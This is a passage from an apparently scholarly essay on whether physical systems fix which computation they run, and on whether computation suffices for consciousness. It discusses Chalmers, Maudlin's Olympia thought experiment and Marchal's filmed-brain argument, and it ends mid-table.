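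*How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), a paper on computation in cognitive science, calls this a compelling response to the triviality arguments. The response excludes Putnam's rock and, almost certainly, Searle's wall. Chalmers would also exclude a wind-up toy or a videotape that goes through the same sequence of states as a person does over a lifetime, since neither could have gone differently in the ways the person could.

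Chalmers admits that his conditions still allow some false implementations. One example is a three-part system in which every part records the complete previous contents of all three. The parts then carry enough information for a mapping to assign the right values in every combination. But the system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Such a system is unlikely to exist, but Chalmers thinks the definition should exclude even the possibility, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves a variable's contents from one place to another, so no fixed region corresponds to that variable.

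### One gate, two functions

A system that meets these conditions can still have more than one computational description. *The projective wave theory of consciousness* (Worden, 2026) gives the example of a logic gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
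| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the third column the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. In the last column it is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Chalmers's counterfactual conditions can't determine which function it computes, because the table already covers what the gate would do with every possible input. Even the difference between Standish's "and" and "or" programs exists in a circuit only once someone has settled which voltage counts as 1.

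Worden gives a similar example from arithmetic. A computer that turns the codes for 3 and 4 into the code for 7 has added them. But if the same codes stand for 2³, 2⁴ and 2⁷, it has multiplied 8 by 16 to get 128.

A computationalist can reply that both examples only change the names of the states. The gate has one pattern of causes and effects, and Chalmers says that a computation is an abstract specification of such a pattern. If experience depends on the pattern, calling the gate AND or OR makes no difference to it. This seems right, though it means that a theory of consciousness needs a broader notion of "the same computation" than programmers use, since they treat AND and OR as different functions.

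Some ambiguities concern which physical states are grouped together, not just how they are labelled. Suppose a gate has three voltage levels. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and middle in every other case. If only the high level counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If the middle level also counts as 1, it computes OR. High means 1 in both descriptions, but the first groups the middle level with low and the second groups it with high. When both inputs are at the middle level, the gate computes 0 from two 0s on the first description and 1 from two 1s on the second. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir says that systems that implement several automata at once undermine the thesis that the right computation is sufficient for a mind.

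Chalmers accepts that there is "no canonical mapping" from an object to the computation it performs. His desktop computer runs a text editor and a clock program at the same time, and anything that implements a complex computation also implements many simpler ones. He therefore thinks a mind should belong to the pair of a system and one of the automata it implements. If a computer ran two programs that were each sufficient for a mind, he would expect two minds.

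On this view, the physical facts about an object determine the set of computations it implements. Matter can therefore select which computations are realised, provided that most computations aren't implemented by any object. But this doesn't guarantee that each brain has only one mind. A brain probably implements several versions of its own activity, some more detailed than others, and more than one could be complex enough for consciousness. This leaves open whether these versions are one experience described in different ways or many experiences in the same head.

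### Parts that have a job to do

The other main repair, the mechanistic account, starts from the idea that a computer's parts have functions, as a heart or a stomach does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system computes on this account if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states according to a rule that depends only on features many different materials could share. A rock doesn't compute because it isn't organised to do anything. A stomach has a function, but it doesn't compute either, because digestion depends on particular chemicals.

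An advantage of the mechanistic account is that it explains how computers can make mistakes. If a calculator with a bad connection gives 5 for 2 + 2, an account based only on causes implies that it correctly computed some other function, whereas the mechanistic account implies that it failed to do what it was for. This bears on Clark's question about which computations give correct answers, because a device's function provides a standard of correctness that its behaviour can fail to meet.

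If functions come from a history of design or natural selection, two systems in exactly the same physical state could compute different things because their histories differ. If experience depended on that difference, physical supervenience would be false. A defender could instead base functions on what the parts currently contribute to the whole, but would then need to explain why one contribution counts as the function and others as side effects.

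Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's more recent robust mapping account, which the same encyclopedia entry describes, uses information instead of functions. A rock that warms in the sun from T to T + 1, T + 2 and T + 3 can be said to compute the sequence 0101 if T and T + 2 count as 0 and the other two temperatures count as 1. Anyone who knows that the temperature is T + 2 knows that the rock is at its second 0, but someone who knows only that its state is 0 doesn't. Anderson and Piccinini disallow this mapping because they require each physical state to give exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the abstract state it stands for. The same test seems to exclude the clock and dial, since a clock reading reveals which step the machine has reached, but it doesn't settle whether Worden's gate computes AND or OR.

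Those who think that the physical facts suffice can combine these requirements. They need only find a physical difference between objects that run a given conscious program and objects that don't, rather than a unique computation in every object. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, proposes a weaker defence, that even if every system computes everything in some sense, the claim that a system implements a particular machine is still substantial relative to a particular way of regarding the system. That may be enough for engineers, who can say how they are regarding a chip. But matter could select conscious computations this way only if physics also determined how to regard the system.

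### An interpreter outside the machine

Searle thinks no such repair will work. In his Chinese Room argument, he had already claimed that a program consists of formal symbol manipulation, which doesn't guarantee meaning. With the example of the wall, he adds that even the symbols aren't intrinsic to physics, because something counts as a 0 or a 1 only if somebody treats it as one. A computationalist can't solve this by adding an interpreter to the theory, because the interpreter's mind would also be a computation and would need another interpreter. Searle avoids the regress by denying that minds are computations.

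In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop (2021) reaches the same conclusion with an argument he calls "dancing with pixies". He begins with a machine of Turing's that cycles through three positions, Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, unless a brake stops it. The machine has many possible futures because the brake may be on or off at any tick, but only one once the inputs are known. If the brake is on for the first tick and off afterwards, the machine goes through Q₁, Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, Q₁, Q₂. A counter that reads 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 can reproduce this sequence if one maps 0 and 1 to Q₁, 2 to Q₂, and so on. Bishop then supposes that a robot is conscious for some period because of the program it runs. Given a record of the robot's inputs, a counter or a rock can go through the same sequence of states by the same kind of mapping. So either experience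 is everywhere or running a program is never enough to produce it, and Bishop rejects the first option as absurd.

Chalmers would reply that the counter reproduces only a trace. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers by imagining a robot that looks at a red square throughout. At each point where its program could branch, an engineer deletes a branch the robot won't use. The deletions don't change the states the robot actually goes through. After enough of them, it can no longer respond to anything but the red square, but Bishop thinks it would be very strange if deleting code that never ran had made its experience disappear. Maudlin uses a similar idea about unused parts in his argument.

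Chalmers objected that the final robot is insensitive to its input, like a clockwork toy. Bishop replied that a broken camera link could freeze the original robot's visual data on a red square, which would also make that robot insensitive to what is in front of it without changing what it experiences. This reply doesn't answer the objection, because the broken link leaves every transition in the program intact. The robot would still respond if the data changed, just as Chalmers says a blind person's visual cortex would respond to stimulation.

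The deletions themselves are harder for Chalmers to answer. But the robot with its unused branches removed still has circuits and a memory whose states cause one another, so somebody who accepts that it is conscious could still deny that a rock is. Nothing in the rock corresponds to those separate parts until someone labels its state at each moment. Bishop's conclusion also requires the premise that a bare series of states is enough, which a computationalist who agrees with Chalmers about parts and causes will deny.

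Worden argues that neural activity is like an encrypted message whose key isn't in the brain, because nothing there specifies how patterns of firing stand for objects. Yet people experience a leaf as having an edge in space without decoding anything. He infers that experience can't come from neural computation, and suggests that it comes from a wave in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, though nobody has detected such a wave. His argument supports the claim that a physical process doesn't determine what its states stand for. To conclude that the process also leaves experience undetermined, he needs the further premise that a state must stand for a leaf before anyone can experience a leaf. A computationalist might reply that the experience depends instead on how the state interacts with other states.

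In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) gives the most general version of the argument. He grants that a transistor can settle into stable voltages on its own. But he argues that treating a range of slightly different voltages as the same symbol takes a "mapmaker", an experiencing agent who decides which differences to ignore. Since computation presupposes a mapmaker, and a mapmaker is already conscious, he concludes that computation can't produce consciousness. He imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages, which could be a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices, depending on the key used to interpret them. He thinks this also defeats the mechanistic account, because the mechanism's parts don't determine which key to use.

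Lerchner's concession about the transistor helps his opponents considerably. If its circuit ignores the difference between 2.0 and 2.1 volts, that is a fact about the circuit, and it was true before anybody described it. Similarly, someone has to decide what counts as a bay to describe a coastline as having six, but the coast has its shape without them. The melody and the share prices may be two uses of one causal structure, as with the gate. Lerchner's argument is stronger against a computationalist who thinks that experience depends on what the symbols mean. Anyone whose theory relies on structure alone has to answer Shagrir's cases instead, in which one device actually has two structures.

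The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* states an assumption that all these arguments depend on, that there is an objective fact about whether a process is conscious and what its experience is like. If a system's computation depends on how someone describes the system, but its experience doesn't, the two can't be the same thing. Most computationalists accept the assumption about experience, so their best reply is to argue that there is also an objective fact about which computation a system runs.

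### Every mapping counts

One can also accept the triviality arguments and keep computationalism, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did in his essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998). He accepted that any object implements any computation under a suitable interpretation, and he was willing to say that the minds in those computations exist whether or not anyone ever makes the interpretation.

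The novelist Greg Egan built *Permutation City* (1994) around a similar idea, the dust theory. A man in the novel makes a digital copy of himself, which counts aloud while a computer runs it. The computer then calculates the copy's moments in a scrambled order and in scattered places. The copy notices nothing and counts as before. The man reasons that if order and location make no difference to the copy, the computer makes no difference either. He concludes that events scattered like dust across the universe already include all the required states, and that the copy's experience assembles itself from them.

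The scrambled run gives this conclusion less support than it seems to. To calculate the copy's tenth moment before its ninth, the computer usually has to work through something equivalent to the first nine, so ordinary causes still connect the moments, which they don't in the dust. Copeland's objection applies here too, because only someone who already knew the copy's whole history could say which specks belonged to it.

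Bishop and the dust theorist agree that if any computation is conscious, a series of states under a suitable mapping is enough for consciousness. Bishop takes this as a reason to reject computationalism, while the dust theorist accepts that even dust runs conscious computations. If the dust theorist is right, matter does not determine which computation runs, since every lump of it runs every program. It is then hard to see why computation would need matter at all. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are as distinct from one another as a rock's states at four successive minutes, so a mapping can label them A, B, A, B just as well.

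Marchal doesn't have to accept that any labelling of any series is a computation, although his position may sound like that. Unlike the rock's four minutes, the countdown program's rule, expressed in arithmetic, determines what happens from a start of 3 or 4 as well as from 2.

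## Maudlin's argument that physical activity cannot fix which computation is conscious

Anyone who says that matter selects the conscious computations has to explain why a rock doesn't run every program. The usual explanation is that the rock wouldn't have responded correctly to other inputs. As Klein points out, Maudlin presupposes that suitable requirements about such counterfactuals stop objects from running every program. His argument concerns the parts of a machine that make those counterfactuals true. These parts may do nothing while the machine runs. If they help determine which program is running but can't affect what anyone feels, then what anyone feels can't depend only on which program is running.

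### Three theses that cannot all be true

Maudlin argues that the following theses are inconsistent:

- For each kind of experience, such as a toothache, there is some program and some starting state of the tape such that any machine that runs the program on that tape has the experience while it does so (the sufficiency condition).
- Nothing has an experience unless one can describe it as a Turing machine performing a nontrivial computation (the necessity condition).
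- Two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period (the supervenience thesis).

The sufficiency condition is the ordinary computationalist thesis. The necessity condition goes further, and a computationalist could do without it. Maudlin includes it because, if something with no interesting computational structure could have a toothache, computation could hardly be what matters in having one.

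To test the theses, Maudlin asks how little physical activity a conscious machine needs. A machine that runs a program must go through the right states and make the right changes to its tape, and it must also be able to respond correctly to any other tape it might have been given. Each state it might have entered leads to further states, so this ability seems to require an enormous amount of activity. Maudlin sets out to show that it requires almost none. He rules out tricks such as saying that a rock on a table is in one state during the minute before 12:01 and in another during the minute after. The machine's states must be physically meaningful, each address on the tape must be a separate object, and the machine's state must be definable without reference to the tape's state.

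### Klara's tape and the armature

The construction starts with a machine called Klara that already runs the right program. It can be made of anything, and Maudlin imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. The machine reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes by filling or draining it.

Two changes to the tape leave Klara's program the same. One can reorder the troughs, as long as Klara has a map of the new order. One can also give an address two locations by joining two troughs with a pipe, so that filling or draining one does the same to the other. Suppose somebody records the order in which Klara visits her addresses during a run that gives her a toothache, then lays out the troughs in that order, adding a connected trough each time she returns to an address. If she repeats the run, she will move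 straight along the row from left to right.

A much simpler device, which Maudlin calls the armature, could now make the same changes to the tape. It is an arm with a hose that travels along the row of troughs. The arm hits a rod to open the drain of each trough Klara drained, and the hose fills each trough she filled, while barriers keep the water out of the others. The armature makes all of Klara's changes in the right order, but it would do the same whatever the troughs contained. If it computes anything, it computes a constant function, which gives the same output for every input, so by the necessity condition it doesn't have a toothache.

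Maudlin objects that the armature fails the computationalist's own test, since it isn't processing any information. He gives the intuition that hoses can't feel pain no more weight than the one about windmills and beer cans. He also finds it exceedingly odd that a computer could take one step every thousand years and spend the other 999 years in pieces, but he doesn't consider this a rational objection.

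### Olympia

Maudlin then adds machinery for cases where the water levels differ from those in Klara's run, and calls the result Olympia, after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman*. In each trough, a latch holds a float at the level the water had when Klara reached the corresponding step. The armature releases the latch as it arrives. If the water is at the recorded level, the float stays where it is. Otherwise the float rises or falls and pulls a chain, which removes a block of wood from the gears of a complete copy of Klara. The block had been holding that copy in the state Klara was in at that step, with its read/write head in that trough. The copy starts running, and another chain stops the armature. One further copy at the end of the row continues the program if the armature gets that far.

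Maudlin then defines Olympia as being in a given state if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the armature is passing a trough at which Klara was in that state during the recorded run. Under this definition, Olympia goes through the states that the program's table requires, whatever the troughs contain.

An example with three troughs shows how this works. Suppose Klara's program uses two addresses, x and y. She checks x, then checks y and leaves it empty, and then returns to x. She leaves x full if exactly one of the two was full, and empty otherwise. She needs a starting state, two possible states at y ("x was empty" and "x was full") and two for her return to x ("fill x" and "drain x"). In the recorded run, x is empty and y is full, so she goes from the starting state to "x was empty" and then to "fill x".

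The row therefore has troughs for x, y and x again, with a pipe joining the first and third. The armature does nothing at the first, drains the second and fills the third. By itself, the armature would always leave x full and y empty, which is correct for only two of the four possible inputs.

| Trough | As recorded: x empty, y full | One trough changed: x empty, y empty |
|---|---|---|
| First (x) | Float stays down; armature does nothing | Float stays down; armature does nothing |
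| Second (y) | Float stays up; armature drains the trough | Float drops and starts the copy of Klara in state "x was empty"; armature stops |
| Third (x) | Float stays down; armature fills the trough | Klara, having found y empty, enters "drain x" and leaves x empty |
| Final contents | x full, y empty | x empty, y empty |

Without the copy of Klara, the armature would have wrongly filled x in the second run, but the recorded run did not need the copy. The program Olympia is running includes the states "x was full" and "drain x", yet only copies of Klara that never move could enter them.

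### Toothaches that depend on idle parts

When Olympia repeats the toothache run, she is running the right program on the right tape, so by the sufficiency condition she has a toothache. Physically, the armature moves, water flows and the latches open. The floats stay still, and the chains are so slack that their links needn't touch. If someone took away the copies of Klara, the physical activity would be exactly the same, so by the supervenience thesis the armature would still have a toothache. But the necessity condition implies that it wouldn't.

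Removing a solar system's worth of clockwork might seem to disturb something, so Maudlin describes two much smaller changes. In his argument by addition, he hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara, where it touches nothing. If a float ever pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam against the metal, so the copies no longer support the right counterfactuals. The computationalist must say that Olympia's toothache has gone, although the metal has affected nothing.

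In his argument by subtraction, Maudlin supposes that Olympia repeats the same run many times while her chains slowly rust. Eventually the chains become so weak that they would snap if a float pulled them. Nothing else in the machine changes at that moment, but from then on the armature's journey is painless. He asks, "Speaking loosely, how can the system know that the critical point has been passed?"

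A computationalist might answer that the physical activity does differ, because different counterfactuals are true of it. Maudlin replies with a pinball table, an example he owes to Kevin Kelly. A ball that starts from the same place at the same speed always takes the same path. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, it still takes that path, and a physicist would explain the path in the same way. Removing the pins changes where the ball would have gone after a different push. Calling this a difference in the ball's activity makes the supervenience thesis empty, because a dualist could then accept the thesis too, by stipulating that any change in the soul is automatically a change in physical activity.

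The same problem arises for brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron's firing during two periods and the records match exactly. They would infer that the person had the same experience both times. But suppose that before the second period, someone cut a connection that played no part in the recorded activity. This would change how the brain would have responded in other circumstances. According to Maudlin, a computationalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious during the first period and not the second.

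### What Maudlin concludes

Maudlin concludes that running a particular program is not sufficient for any form of mentality. He allows that having a certain computational structure may still be necessary for consciousness or intelligence, but then the physical activity would have to support the program's counterfactuals directly, which it doesn't in Olympia.

Maudlin's argument leaves room for minds that aren't biological. If neurons were replaced with silicon parts that pass electrical pulses to one another, or with tanks that pass pulses of water, the system would keep the brain's pattern of causal interaction, and Maudlin has no objection to the view that it would be conscious. Olympia matches the brain only if we also drop the requirement that causes connect the parts. An intact chain carries information about the water level even when slack, because it would have moved if the level had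 been different. A slack chain that has rusted doesn't carry that information. So Maudlin rejects the view that experience depends only on such informational connections, and leaves open the view that it depends on causal ones.

Maudlin thinks the argument also counts against computational theories of intelligence and understanding, though less directly, because these depend partly on what someone could do. Olympia could run a program that produces intelligent sentences. With the second blocks in place, she would produce the same sentences in the same way, and it would be strange to say she no longer meant anything by them.

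Marchal gives up the supervenience thesis instead. Most published replies try to avoid the choice.

### Whether Olympia really runs the program

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, denies that Olympia computes during the recorded run. Barnes requires a computation's input to be an active cause of the computing. In the three-trough example, the armature drains y because it hits a rod, and the water in y plays no part in causing this. If this disqualifies Olympia, the sufficiency condition doesn't imply that she has a toothache, and the contradiction disappears.

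However, the water in y does hold up the float, and if it hadn't, a copy of Klara would have stopped the armature. We ordinarily count a pillar as a cause of the roof's staying up. Barnes can insist that holding something in place isn't active enough, which is plausible but needs an argument. Requiring active causes also brings Barnes close to Maudlin, who thinks a mind depends on which causes are at work. They differ mainly over whether a theory with this extra requirement is still computational. The requirement would defeat Marchal's view, since no number in arithmetic actively causes another, but someone who thinks matter selects the conscious computation could welcome it.

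Christopher Maloney (1999), in *Re: Implementation*, a post to a mailing list where Marchal was defending Maudlin's argument, complains that Olympia is a version of the rock. Her troughs, rods and barriers all encode one particular run, just as the mapping for a rock does. One could even define a rock's states to match the run and build a computer around it to take over if the input were different. The comparison fits the armature, which is why Maudlin denies that the armature runs the program, but it fits Olympia as a whole less well. Although she was built from a recording, she follows the table on every possible tape, which is the condition that was supposed to exclude the rock. If a rock with a standby computer counts as running the program, that is a problem for anyone who relies on the condition.

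In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein instead disqualifies Olympia because of her architecture. He classes machines that merely reproduce a series of changes as what Turing called O-machines, even if they would have behaved like Turing machines on other inputs. An O-machine adds to an ordinary machine an "oracle" that supplies certain answers without working them out by the machine's rules. Klein identifies a machine's basic operations by the places where one could intervene. If someone switched Klara from "fill x" to "drain x" on her way back from y, she would drain x. While Olympia's armature is moving, none of its parts is in either state, so there is nothing to switch. Klein accepts that Olympia computes, but argues that she doesn't do so as a Turing machine does and therefore doesn't undermine claims about systems with a Turing machine's architecture.

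This seems a good reply for someone who already thinks that experience depends on a computation's method. The sufficiency condition would then cover only machines with the right operations, not every machine that satisfies the table. Chalmers's requirement that a system's states have separate parts would also exclude Olympia, because the armature's position has no parts to correspond to the parts of Klara's state. But the reply excludes Olympia because her working parts are too simple, so it doesn't apply to a machine that keeps all of Klara's working parts and loses only the counterfactuals.

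### Whether the armature is enough

Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, thinks Maudlin's reasoning must be faulty because it would also prove that no machine can multiply. She imagines a multiplying machine made of tanks and a hose, in which the water level in a tank represents a number. If one of the two numbers is always zero, the answer is always zero, and the hose only has to knock out stoppers. The machine counts as multiplying, rather than just always giving zero, because it has extra apparatus that would handle other numbers but is never used. The physical activity is the same with or without that apparatus. By Maudlin's reasoning, multiplying therefore couldn't depend on physical activity, and a computational theory of multiplication would be impossible. Hardcastle takes this conclusion to be absurd.

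She argues that Maudlin has confused a program with a particular computation. Multiplying zero by seven on one occasion depends on what happens on that occasion, whereas running a multiplication program also depends on what would happen with other numbers. Similarly, she says, having a particular experience depends on concurrent activity, while being a conscious system also depends on unrealised possibilities. On her view, the bare armature therefore has the experience, although it isn't a conscious system. The same is true of leaves in her garden that the wind blows for a moment into a pattern matching her brain state on waking, which briefly have the experience without being conscious.

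The multiplication example is less damaging than it looks. Nobody holds that whether a machine is multiplying depends only on its activity at the time. We accept that it depends partly on parts the machine isn't using, so there is no supervenience thesis about multiplication to contradict. Muhlestein makes a related point in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* (2013). Getting 42 from 6 and 7 is all there is to multiplying them correctly, but whether a computation also produces a feeling is the question in dispute. Treating the cases alike assumes that the feeling is nothing more than the computation.

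Hardcastle's positive view is consistent, but it requires large concessions. She abandons the necessity condition, so an experience no longer requires a nontrivial computation. She says that to have a particular experience is just to exhibit the appropriate pair of input and output, which is close to the behaviourism Maudlin was trying to exclude. Her view also allows toothaches in systems that aren't conscious. Someone worried about pain would still be concerned about such a toothache, even if the system that has it doesn't qualify as conscious.

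### Whether idle parts can matter

The most direct reply is to reject the supervenience thesis, which Maloney thinks is obviously false of machines like Olympia. Which program a system runs depends on the whole system, including any parts that do not move, so if experience depends on the program, it depends on those parts too. In a second post the next day, he worked through a small Olympia with five troughs. If the copies of Klara work, the device applies a logical function to any two inputs. If second blocks disable them, it runs a different program, which makes certain changes for one particular input and stops for any other. A computationalist should therefore expect the blocks to make a difference to experience.

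Maloney is right that the blocks change the program, but Maudlin says so himself. His question is how they could change a toothache. Marchal put this to Maloney in the same exchange. During the recorded run, he wrote, the block's only role is to explain why the machine would have given a correct answer to other inputs. Someone who thinks it matters to experience is really attaching experience to a whole set of possible computations, and this is what Marchal means by abandoning physical supervenience. (Standish has a different reason for denying that the copies are idle, which is that in a many-worlds universe they run in other branches.)

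Marchal's answer is a little hasty, because Maloney can say that experience depends on the whole physical structure present at the time, whether or not it moves. Experience would then still depend on matter, and matter could still select which computation is conscious. However, this connection is much weaker than the one Maudlin describes, and it has odd consequences. Maloney notes a continuous range of machines between one that can handle any input and one that breaks on every input but one. If Olympia's chains, which have never pulled anything, rust through one at a time, either her toothache ends when one particular chain breaks or it weakens slightly with each break.

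Mallah makes a more careful attempt in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007). He imagines a computer made from a chaotic heap of switches and wires, many of which carry irrelevant signals. The switches' activity alone would not reveal what the machine was computing. One would have to trace which switches affect which, so he concludes that activity alone can't be what matters. But he doesn't think every counterfactual matters. A machine that would fail on the wrong input still performs a computation, though a different one, and this may be enough for consciousness. A machine that only replays the right activity, without checking at each step whether anything has gone wrong, performs no interesting computation.

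This weakens the argument by addition. With the second blocks in place, Olympia would jam on an unexpected tape, which makes her a machine that would derail, so on Mallah's view her toothache might survive. It is less effective against the argument by subtraction. Once the chains are weak enough to snap, a moving float would not affect the armature, which would keep going. Olympia is then a mere replay, and her toothache does depend on the strength of chains that nothing pulls.

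Campero and colleagues report Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have become active. If so, anaesthetics change what the brain does as well as what it could have done, so their effects don't show that experience depends on unused possibilities. Even xenon, a chemically inert gas, removes consciousness at high concentrations, though how such gases do this is still not fully understood. If xenon blocks a mechanism that was about to act, it isn't inert in Maudlin's sense, because it changes the brain's activity. A proper test would need a drug that blocked only mechanisms the brain wasn't going to use, and few people would expect that drug to make a patient unconscious.

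*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a condition meant to exclude both the replay and Olympia. A system's alternatives count only if the component that would carry them out is also active in producing the system's present state. The armature fails this condition because it has no alternatives, and Olympia fails it because the copies of Klara that would carry out its alternatives are inactive. A brain can meet the condition because largely the same neurons respond to one sight as would have responded to another. The severed connection is also no longer a problem, provided it was inactive.

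Maudlin could accept nearly all of this, since he suggested that a system's physical activity must directly support its counterfactuals. Under this condition, satisfying the program's table is no longer enough, though the material still doesn't matter. The condition assumes that active parts and unused possibilities go together, but two other thought experiments separate them.

### Replays that leave the machinery running

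Muhlestein imagines an emulation of a man called Woody on a huge grid of identical cells, each with a lamp, a few light detectors and a simple logic unit. The cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and is off otherwise. A large enough grid can run any program. The experimenters give Woody the smell of roses and ask whether he is conscious. He says that he is and that he smells a lovely rose. Because they stored all the random numbers in advance, they can reset the grid and repeat the run exactly.

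They film the lamps during one run and project the film onto the grid during the next, so that each filmed cell's light falls on the same cell. Every lamp is already doing what the film shows, so the run is unchanged. But a cell can no longer signal "off" if the film shows it on, because the projected light would still reach its neighbours' detectors, so Woody could no longer respond properly to a different smell. All his cells are working, unlike Olympia's idle copies, and each still sets its lamp according to what it detects.

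The counterfactuals hold again if the experimenters install a device that would switch off the projector if the input changed. They also hold if the experimenters merely promise to switch it off themselves, in which case, Muhlestein writes, "Woody is presumably conscious to the degree that we keep our promises". He finds this unacceptable, but he also finds it unacceptable to say that counterfactuals don't matter, because the armature and Putnam's rock would then count as conscious. He therefore rejects computationalism.

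One objection is that the projector, unlike Maudlin's second block, adds light to the grid. Muhlestein replies that the lamps could be dimmer when the projector is on, to keep the total light the same, and that twice as much light wouldn't matter to a computationalist anyway.

In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum avoid this complication with a simulated network of five neurons and two inputs. Green light switches on both inputs and makes all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switches on only one input and makes only one neuron fire. They recorded each neuron's voltage under green light, then imposed the recording with a simulated voltage clamp, a device that monitors a neuron and injects current only if its voltage departs from a set value. When they showed the network red light, the clamp supplied the missing input and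 all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When they showed it green light, the clamp injected no current, so the neurons affected one another just as they would have without it, but the network could no longer have responded in any other way.

Gidon, Aru and Larkum call the clamp a counterfactual eraser. Whether the clamp is off, or on with nothing to correct, the neurons do the same things for the same reasons. A computationalist who thinks this network's computation produces an experience of green must say that flipping the switch can alter or remove the experience. Readers who think five neurons are too few can imagine a larger network. The result depends on whether the clamp really changes the computation, not on the simulation, which mainly confirms that the clamp works as described.

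*Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (Klein, 2008) gives a reason to doubt Maudlin's argument. Klein accepts that experience depends on activity, and argues that running a program does too. On his theory, computational activity consists entirely of changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing, so a system can run a program on some inputs even if it would fail on others. The extra structure that Maudlin adds to the armature is therefore unnecessary for computing. A brain would still be running its program on its current input if a connection it wasn't using were severed, and so would Bishop's robot if an engineer deleted its unused branches.

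Klein's theory also suggests an answer to the projector and the clamp. A wine glass packed in foam wouldn't break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile, because fragility depends on how the glass is made. Similarly, each of Woody's cells and each of the five neurons is still disposed to respond to its neighbours. The projector and the clamp would block some of the usual effects of those responses, as the foam would stop the glass from breaking. If the computation depends on the dispositions at work in the parts, neither device has erased the computation.

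On this theory, it is hard to explain what the armature lacks. A part that drains a trough because it is full and a part that drains it whatever it contains both drain it when it is full. If a program need only work on the actual input, the second part seems to be enough, and the armature would be conscious after all. Klein can't exclude it by appealing only to what would happen if the trough were empty, since he wants to allow systems that fail on other inputs. He seems to need something like Barnes's condition, that the water in the trough makes the part act. That condition concerns physical causes, which a program's table of states and symbols doesn't include.

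## Marchal's argument from a filmed brain

A materialist can escape the first seven steps of Marchal's argument by replying that the universe is too small to run the dovetailer. Marchal intends his eighth step to block this reply. He wants to show that a computationalist can't tie an experience to the physical activity of whatever runs the computation, even if the universe runs very few computations. Marchal says we would then have to link a pain felt at a certain place and time to a type of computation, rather than to the state of a machine at that place and time.

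Marchal therefore argues against physical supervenience by keeping a brain's activity the same while removing the computation. He writes in his memoir that he found this paradox in 1984 and at first saw it as a serious difficulty for computationalism, much as Maudlin later did. By 1986 he saw it as an argument for the reversal. Twenty years after the Toulouse conference, he retold it in English in three posts to the Everything List.

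### Alice's lucky exam

*MGA 1* (Marchal 2008) begins with Alice, who has had an artificial brain since early childhood and is taking a maths exam. One of her logic gates breaks and fails to send a signal to the next gate. By chance, a particle from an explosion a billion light years away hits that next gate at the same moment and has the same effect as the missing signal. Another particle then repairs the broken gate. Alice passes the exam and can later tell her mother what she was thinking as she solved the problem. Marchal raises the number of broken gates to 2,440, and finally supposes that every gate is broken for the whole exam and that particles replace all the missing signals. He asks whether Alice was then a zombie, someone who behaves normally but has no experience.

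Marchal thinks that anyone who accepts both computationalism and physical supervenience must say Alice was conscious. On a mechanical theory of mind, a gate responds to the signals it receives in the same way whether they come from another gate or from an explosion. Since every gate does what it would have done anyway, the activity in Alice's brain is the same.

Standish agreed, provided that the gates controlling Alice's behaviour still worked. He compared her to a conscious computer that a tornado assembles by chance in a junkyard. Jason Resch, another member of the list, was unsure. He imagined Alice's gates scattered over a field, with cosmic rays making each one fire at the right moment. He doubted that anyone would call the field conscious, since each gate would perform only a trivial operation and nothing would combine the results. Marchal agreed about the field but said that Alice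 was different, because the rays really fixed her brain. If her gates stay broken throughout the exam, it is hard to see what difference remains, since they affect one another no more than the gates in the field do. Marchal also said in his next post that the gates' positions are irrelevant.

Marchal also compared the case to teleportation. Suppose a machine rebuilds a traveller from a description that a random process happened to produce. A computationalist should expect the traveller to be conscious, because nothing in the rebuilt brain shows where the description came from. That seems right, but the luck ends once the brain starts working, and from then on its parts drive one another. In Alice's exam, luck replaces those causes at every step. So a computationalist can accept that the traveller is conscious and still doubt whether Alice is.

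### From the brain to the film

In *MGA 2*, Marchal (2008) replaces the luck with a device that works every time. Alice is now dreaming that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom. Marchal chooses a dream so that he can leave out her surroundings, since a sleeper has almost no inputs or outputs. Her brain is a network of NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0 and can be combined to make any logic circuit. Since only the computation is supposed to matter, Marchal flattens the network into a plane and replaces its wires with beams of light. He puts it between two glass plates, in a fluid crystal. If light falls anywhere on the line between two gates, the crystal sends a beam along that line in the right direction.

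Someone saves the state of the network at the start of the dream and films the network while the dream runs. They then restore the saved state and run the dream again. This time some of the gates fail, but a projector throws the film onto the network at the correct scale and speed, and its light triggers the beams that the broken gates should have sent. More gates fail until the film is supplying every beam.

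Marchal (2008), in *MGA 3*, then starts removing things, and Standish describes a similar series. The table combines their versions.

| Change | Premise |
|---|---|
| Beams of light replace the wires | The parts' material and position don't matter if the computation is the same |
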